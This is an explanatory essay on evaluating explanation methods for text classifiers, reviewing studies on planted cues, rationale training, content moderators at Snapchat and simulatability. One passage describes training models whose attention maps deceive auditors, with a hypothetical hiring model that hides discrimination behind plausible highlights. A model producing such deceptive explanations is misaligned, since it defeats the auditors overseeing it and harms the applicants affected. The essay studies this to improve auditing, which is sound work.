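In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) closed this gap by making the original text useless for predicting the label. They gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A classifier that ignores this planted cue cannot expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r, where r is the probability that a review keeps its original label. With random labels, r is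 0.5 and the limit is 50%. The team's classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles.

Its attention weights barely reflected this. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The team trained the model ten more times, and the articles' average share of attention over all 11 runs was 10.3%.

They also tested models in which one part selects words and another classifies the review from those words alone. Nearly all of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of the review carried the cue, some models missed a few of them and selected articles from the other half, so their rationales suggested a false reason alongside the true one.

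Nobody would explain why a beer review is positive by marking "the", so the nearly perfect rationales would have almost no overlap with human ones. An explanation that highlighted "the best I have ever had" would score well despite being almost entirely wrong about what the model relied on.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that a model may also rely on the absence of a cue. If only positive reviews contained "zilp", a model could label every review without it as negative, and those reviews would have no word to highlight. In their experiments with images, explanation methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

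Planted cues are limited as evidence because they are strong and simple, whereas a real model may combine weak evidence from dozens of words. A method that finds a planted word may still miss subtler reasons. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method with subtle cues if it misses an obvious one. Bastings and colleagues also tested each model only once and did not study large language models. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic data, acknowledges that such settings may appear primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory for testing explanation methods before deployment.

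### Training models to match human rationales

Researchers can raise overlap directly by training a model on human rationales. A common approach, which SRA took with hate speech, is to penalise differences between the model's attention and the human marks:

total loss = classification loss + λ × rationale loss

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. If overlap rises after training with this penalty, the model may have started to rely on the words people marked, or its attention may have changed with little effect on which words it relies on. A gain in accuracy doesn't show which happened, because the penalty could improve accuracy in some other way.

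Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, designed controls to separate these possibilities. They trained four versions each of BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. The first version was trained to attend to human rationales, and the second to the same number of randomly chosen words, taken from outside the human rationale wherever possible. The third was trained to spread its attention evenly, and the fourth had no attention training. The tasks were classifying film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether a text was for or against something.

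Attention training improved classification, especially with only 100 or 200 training examples, but random words often worked about as well as human rationales. Spreading attention evenly made little difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention training mostly adds noise, which stops a model from memorising its training examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that there was no real pattern to learn. Models without attention training soon began to memorise the examples, while attention training with either human or random words hindered this.

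They also explained the models' outputs with SHAP. Models whose attention matched human rationales more closely did not have SHAP scores that matched those rationales more closely. They note that *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, a 2025 study by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, found a similar result with other explanation methods. Either the training barely changed what the models relied on, or the explanation methods could not detect the change.

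The team planted a cue to help distinguish these explanations. They took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed, where following the cue always gives the wrong answer. The table shows macro F1 scores for classification, averaged over three runs, for models trained with the cue in 75% of the reviews. Each model was trained with one of the five rationale losses the team tried.

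| Model | Attention trained on | Unmodified reviews | Reversed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | nothing | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT | random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT | human rationales | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa | nothing | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa | random words | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | human rationales | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Human rationales helped here in a way that random words did not. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so the benefit did not come merely from directing attention away from it. The human marks seem to have taught BERT to use the content of a review when the punctuation was no help. But when the content and the punctuation conflicted, BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time. Someone who saw only that its attention had moved towards sensible words would not have known this. The advantage of human rationales also depended on the rationale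 loss. With a different loss, human and random words gave DeBERTa identical scores.

The classification scores clearly showed reduced reliance on punctuation, but SHAP did not. Testing a model on reviews that contradict a suspected shortcut was therefore more informative than examining its highlights, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

Kamp and colleagues found similarly uneven benefits from rationale training. They trained four small models with rationales on 14 versions of six datasets and compared each with the same model trained without them. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 comparisons. The improvement was consistent across runs in only ten, five of them for BERT and none for GPT-Neo. Even these results are uncertain because each model had only three runs. BERT gained most at detecting arguments on topics missing from its training data, where its F1 rose by 14%,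 compared with 1% on familiar topics. They did not test training on random words, so some of this gain could also come from added noise.

### Raising overlap without raising faithfulness

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) gives a more direct comparison because it reports how overlap and faithfulness change when systems learn from human highlights. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained one model to select words and another to classify the text using them. They could train the pair to match human highlights, to do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, or to do both. They compared the pair with earlier systems, including FRESH and A2R, which also classify texts from selected words. Scores in the table are normalised, and higher is better.

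| System | Extra training | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | none | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| FRESH | human highlights | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| A2R | none | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A2R | human highlights | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| REFER | faithfulness tests | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| REFER | human highlights | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| REFER | both | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Plausibility here means similarity to human highlights. Training FRESH on those highlights raised its plausibility score fourfold but hardly changed its faithfulness. The most faithful version of REFER had a much lower plausibility score than the versions trained on human highlights. The last row shows that a system can do well on both plausibility and faithfulness. But the faithfulness scores of the trained versions have a weakness, because REFER learned to pass the same kinds of test that were then used to score it.

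Developers can also deliberately train a model to give misleading explanations. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), by Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, describes a way to train models whose attention weights might deceive an auditor. Earlier critics had altered the weights after training, so defenders could reply that no real model would produce them. Pruthi and colleagues instead changed the training, so the model used the misleading weights in its calculations. In one setting, the resulting attention maps seemed more believable to people than those from an alternative method, even though they were more deceptive.

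A company might train a model to rank job applications while penalising any attention to "he" or "she". The model could still learn the applicant's sex, because its earlier layers mix information between words before the final attention weights are applied. An auditor would see attention on "managed a team" and "ten years' experience", the same phrases a recruiter would mark, so overlap would be high whether or not the model discriminated.

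Once a system has learned to match human rationales, a high overlap score shows that the training worked, and is no longer even indirect evidence of what the model relied on. Comparing its score with that of a system trained only on labels is also misleading, because only the first system was trained to do what the score measures.

### Whether to reward plausibility

Some researchers think evaluations should not reward plausibility at all. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users want an explanation to help them understand how the model reached a decision, not to persuade them that the decision is correct, even when it is. Designing a system to be convincing therefore serves a different goal from the user's, and Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue".

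*Sensible AI* (2022) adds a psychological reason for concern, drawing on organisational theorist Karl Weick's argument that people making sense of events look for a good story more than an accurate one. If he is right, someone who has a plausible explanation is unlikely to keep looking for the true one. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who might not examine a highlighted image closely enough to notice that the model relies on a spurious pattern. This argument is theoretical and does not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes.

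These objections are strongest against choosing an explanation method because its highlights look right. They do not rule out comparing highlights with human rationales to find faults in a model. Wang and Wang criticise overlap as a measure of explanations, but they also say that one purpose of explanations is to find mismatches between a model and human knowledge. A developer with a faithful method would therefore look for cases of low overlap instead of trying to eliminate them.

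In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, a model relies on a shortcut in 100, and a good explanation method reveals it in 90 of them, all with low overlap. In the other 900, the model relies on sensible words, but 300 still have low overlap because the annotator marked different words or the method made a mistake. Only 90 of the 390 low-overlap highlights, or 23%, reveal the shortcut, so a single low score is weak evidence that the model used it. But if the shortcut is always the same word, that word will appear in all 90, while the words in the other 300 will probably vary. The developer can then change that word in new reviews and see whether the model's answers change.

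This approach fails if the method cannot detect the shortcut. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known cue and check that their chosen method highlights it. Because the results of Bastings and colleagues varied so much, the test model should be as similar as possible to the real one.

Another defence is that people need to understand explanations as well as trust their accuracy. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) accept that matching human expectations does not make an explanation correct, because a faithful explanation should show spurious reasons too. But they argue that explanations are easier to understand when they match people's expectations, so overlap can count as a measure of understandability. They add that people can also learn to understand a surprising explanation, for example by realising that a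 model does depend on punctuation.

Results from Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah show that an explanation can match what a person would expect, be accurate for one review, and still give a false impression of the model. In one positive film review, SHAP gave "memorable" a high score of 0.48 and "for" a score near zero. A reader might infer that all strongly positive words get similarly high scores and that the model ignores words like "for". The researchers tested both ideas as rules on other reviews. Words more positive than "memorable" scored at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time, and common words such as "the" and "of" scored between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time.

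Overlap scores for understandability also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) compared image explanations with outlines, boxes and points drawn from the same objects, using several scores and cut-offs, and found that these choices changed the results. An explanation may therefore seem more understandable only because its shape suits the outline, box or point it is compared with.

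If two explanations are equally faithful, it seems reasonable to prefer the one that people understand more easily, and overlap could help identify it. But equal scores on a faithfulness test do not guarantee equal faithfulness. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains "superb", "9/10" or both, and 0.50 if it contains neither. For a review with both, the rationales "superb" and "9/10" each have a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal in ERASER's version of the test. Each also has a comprehensiveness of 0, because removing one leaves the other. Since the scores are the same, using overlap with a human rationale that marks only "superb" to choose between them would favour that word and hide the model's dependence on ratings.

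A rationale that includes both has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, so the tests identify the complete rationale if someone proposes it. But its F1 against the human rationale is lower than that of "superb" alone, so overlap is a safe tie-breaker only between explanations that already include everything the model relied on, such as two layouts of the same highlights.

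## Content moderators and other users: whether higher overlap means more useful explanations

People can understand an explanation and still make no better use of the model's output. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) define usefulness as what an explanation adds to the prediction alone when someone has to make a decision. They point out that a person might find an explanation of why a claim is misleading convincing and accurate, yet still share the claim on social media. They accept overlap with human rationales as a short-term measure for benchmarks, but not as evidence of usefulness.

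### What people want from an explanation

Which explanations are useful depends on the user. In Sen and colleagues' terms, moderators and recruiters are decision makers, while social scientists looking for patterns are sense makers. Developers have different needs from both groups.

| Use | Typical user | Direct measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to accept an output | moderator, recruiter | more correct decisions, or equally good ones in less time |
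| Finding a model's faults | developer | more faults found |
| Predicting a model's behaviour | developer | more outputs predicted correctly |
| Discovering patterns | social scientist | patterns that hold in new texts |

An explanation can be very useful even when it has no overlap with human rationales. Suppose a classifier flags "My sister is a nurse and she hasn't slept for two days" as sexist and highlights "sister" and "she". Annotators would mark nothing in this harmless post, so the highlight's precision is 0. But a moderator can see at once that the flag is a mistake, and if the highlight is faithful, a developer learns that the model reacts to words for women. A social scientist studying sexism, however, learns nothing about it from the highlight. For sense makers such as social scientists, Sen and colleagues suggest using human rationales as a starting point for theories instead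 of as a standard to match.

### Professional moderators at Snapchat

The best evidence about moderators comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech*, in which Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged whether 2,400 English posts broke the platform's policy. They saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The team varied the order of the three settings and used every block of posts in all three.

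| | Description of the rule | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who said they used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who preferred this kind | 8% | 84% |

The only significant effect was that the tagged phrases reduced average time. They saved 7.4% of the roughly 18 seconds moderators spent on a post, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The three moderators who became slower with tags had all started with the tagged posts. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that these moderators were still adjusting to posts unlike those they usually review.

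Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The researchers had not expected a change, because the moderators already knew the policy well. They measured accuracy against crowd workers' labels, although platforms usually treat moderators' own decisions as correct. Because the researchers assumed that a policy determines the right answer, they avoided the disagreement found among annotators of hate speech.

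The experiment does not show that highlighted words alone save time, because it had no setting with plain highlights. The tags also told moderators each phrase's role under the policy, and token overlap does not measure this. If a system labelled "immigrants" as the comparison and "are parasites" as the target, its token F1 would still be 1.

The experiment also does not compare high and low overlap between machine and human rationales. Human annotators tagged the phrases, because the best published model for the task had an F1 of only 53% and the researchers did not want its mistakes to affect the results. The researchers did add some errors deliberately. A tenth of the posts broke the policy but had partly wrong explanations, with one correct tag removed and a false one added. Another tenth were harmless, with tags altered to make the posts look like violations.

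Moderators were not significantly less accurate on either group than they were without an explanation. Some noticed the errors and complained about them, and moderators stressed that they still needed to read the post for context. Less experienced people may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that wrong explanations might persuade crowd workers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. In the Snapchat study, better explanations made moderators faster but did not visibly improve their decisions.

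### Judging whether an answer is right

*F1 is Not Enough!* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) tested more directly whether overlap predicts how well people judge a question-answering system's output. It used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. A system answers each question and selects the sentences that support its answer. The researchers divided 40 participants among three systems and the human annotations, and asked them to judge whether 25 answers were correct.

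The baseline predicted the answer and the supporting sentences separately. The second system answered using only the sentences it had selected. The third had a training penalty for answers and explanations that did not fit together. In the table, joint F1 combines the scores for the answer and the explanation, and the last column compares the share of correct judgements with the baseline's.

| System | Explanation F1 | Explanation recall | Joint F1 | Users' correct judgements |
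|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.3 | 85.3 | 52.5 | – |
| Answers from selected sentences only | 80.1 | 85.5 | 50.7 | +9.2% |
| Trained with the penalty | 75.6 | 93.3 | 49.7 | +10.8% |

Of the three systems, users judged answers best with the one that had the lowest explanation F1. Joint F1, which HotpotQA's public leaderboard uses to rank systems, ranked the three in the reverse order of users' performance. Recall matched the order of users' performance, but this is weak evidence for recall. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so an irrelevant score would match one time in six, and the researchers compared more than a dozen scores.

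One of their examples shows how F1 can fail to reflect an explanation's usefulness. The question asks for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. One sentence says that Ghanzi is in the middle of the Kalahari, and another gives the Kalahari's area. A system answers correctly, but its explanation consists of the first sentence and an irrelevant one about Ghanzi. The explanation's F1 is 0.5, yet the user can't use it to check the area. Replacing the first sentence with the one that gives the Kalahari's area would leave F1 at 0.5 but let the user check the answer.

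F1 can penalise an explanation that exposes a mistake, as it can with agreement errors in grammar. If a system gives the area of the wrong desert, highlighting the sentence the figure came from does not raise its F1 score.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), covered ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard. Automatic scores such as F1 correlated poorly with people's ratings of explanation quality. The scores also became less informative the more researchers used them as targets, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

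### Predicting what a model will do

Forward simulation tests whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output, including its mistakes. One group sees only the texts, while a comparable group also sees the explanations. As *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines it, simulatability is the difference in their performance:

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

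If people correctly predict a model's label for 80 reviews out of 100 without highlights and 88 with them, simulatability is 8 percentage points. The measure needs no gold rationale, but it can show little gain if people predict most labels correctly without highlights. In the *UNIREX* (2021) user study on short film reviews, people who saw no rationale predicted the model's label correctly 92% of the time. Even human rationales did not bring accuracy close to 100%, partly because they justify the correct label and the model sometimes gives another one.

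An explanation can also reveal the model's label without showing how the model chose it. If a review contains both praise and complaints and only "superb" is highlighted, people will guess that the label is positive, but they may still not know how the model weighs praise against complaints. A harder test is to show people an explanation for one text and ask them to predict the model's output for related texts.

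For explanations written in sentences, similarity to human explanations does not reliably indicate simulatability. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human explanations improved people's predictions by 14.7 percentage points on commonsense questions and 4.3 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. But BLEU, which measures how much of a text's wording matches a human-written one, did not correlate with simulatability after adjustment for explanations that gave the answer away.

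Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared highlights on overlap, faithfulness and simulatability in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They used FEVER and SNLI, the source of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. For "A woman is asleep on a train" and "A woman is running for a bus", an explanation could highlight:

- a single word, such as "asleep";
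- a pair of words, such as "asleep" and "running";
- a pair of phrases, such as "asleep on a train" and "running for a bus".

They calculated each kind of explanation in three ways for BERT and BART on two datasets, which gave 12 comparisons. In each comparison, they matched the number of highlighted words. The table averages the detailed results. Overlap is average precision, a score similar to AUPRC, and simulation gain is in F1 points.

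| Explanation | Overlap with people | Overlap of random words | Simulation gain | Most comprehensive in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 64.9 | 68.4 | 3.1 | 7 of 12 |
| Word pairs | 73.4 | 71.1 | 3.0 | 5 of 12 |
| Phrase pairs | 73.5 | 71.0 | 4.8 | 0 of 12 |

The ranking by overlap only partly matches the ranking by simulation gain. Phrase pairs have the highest overlap on average and the largest simulation gain. Word pairs have almost the same overlap, but they help with simulation no more than single words, which have lower overlap than random selection. The ranking by comprehensiveness is the reverse of the ranking by overlap, although phrase pairs did best on sufficiency in 7 of the 12 comparisons.

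Individual results differ more sharply. For BART on FEVER, word pairs found with a method similar to integrated gradients had the highest overlap, 71.0, but a simulation gain of only 1.3 points. Single words chosen by Shapley values had an overlap of 59.4 and a gain of 6.7 points, so choosing between the two by overlap would mean choosing the less helpful one.

These gains come from a trained model used in place of a person. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such simulations correlate with human results, but a model may use patterns in the highlights that a person would miss. The results also depended on how the explanation was presented. BERT usually gained more when the explanation followed the text, while BART usually gained more when symbols marked the highlighted words within the text, as in the table.

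### Satisfaction and persuasion

Asking people whether they like an explanation seems an obvious alternative to measuring overlap, but people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that almost any explanation raises users' satisfaction. They tested this by teaching chess tactics to online workers. One group received recommended moves with no explanation. A second received empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

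Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the experiment does not support the claim that any explanation is more satisfying than none. It does show that groups can differ in learning without differing significantly in satisfaction. On later puzzles without help, the group given informative explanations averaged 0.129, significantly higher than the 0.102 of the group given empty ones. The group given no explanations averaged 0.110, not significantly different from the informative group. The researchers had excluded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, so even the significant result needs repeating. A small 2019 study they cite gives better support for their original claim. In that study, empty explanations in a nutrition app raised trust about as much as real ones.

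People can even prefer the less effective system. Schuff and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with another. The Snapchat moderators, by contrast, preferred the tags that made them faster. The five learners who rated explanations of grammatical corrections may or may not have given the highest ratings to the explanations that helped them most.

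Persuasive explanations can also change the judgement that researchers are trying to measure. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible people found answers to commonsense questions. Participants saw an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, one against it, or both. The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from other people who had seen no arguments. The table shows the effect of arguments for the answer.

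| Question set | Answer | No argument | Argument in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | right | 4.10 | 3.84 |
| Social situations | wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| General knowledge | right | 4.35 | 3.91 |
| General knowledge | wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less so. The gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers shrank by more than 40% in both sets. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may infer that it is only plausible. Whatever the cause, a system that added a supporting argument to every answer would make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

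When people rate an explanation, a persuasive argument for a wrong label may get a high rating because it has changed their minds. Overlap avoids this problem, since annotators mark their reasons without seeing the machine's explanation. But neither ratings nor overlap show whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.012 between the plausibility ratings of written explanations and how accurately people could predict the model's behaviour from them. Noise in the ratings does not explain this, because different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with one another.

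### The missing test for moderators

No published study appears to have tested whether moderators decide better or faster when a machine's highlights overlap more with human rationales. The HotpotQA results are a reason not to assume that they do, but moderators differ from people checking factual answers. Moderators know the policy, and the words that matter to their decision are often in a single short post.

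To test whether higher overlap helps moderators, researchers would need to show the same post to different moderators with high-overlap highlights, low-overlap highlights of the same length, or no highlights. Comparing performance between high-overlap and low-overlap posts would not be enough, because overlap is probably higher on posts with obvious slurs, which are easier to judge anyway. The test would also need many posts that the model had wrongly flagged, with human rationales marking the text closest to a violation in each. Otherwise, highlights that made moderators accept every flag would look helpful.

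The study would have to be large. Calabrese and colleagues' estimate of 1.34 seconds has a standard error of 0.32, even though each moderator judged 800 posts per setting. If the difference between high and low overlap were half that estimate, a study of the same size would have just over a 50% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require nearly twice as many judgements.
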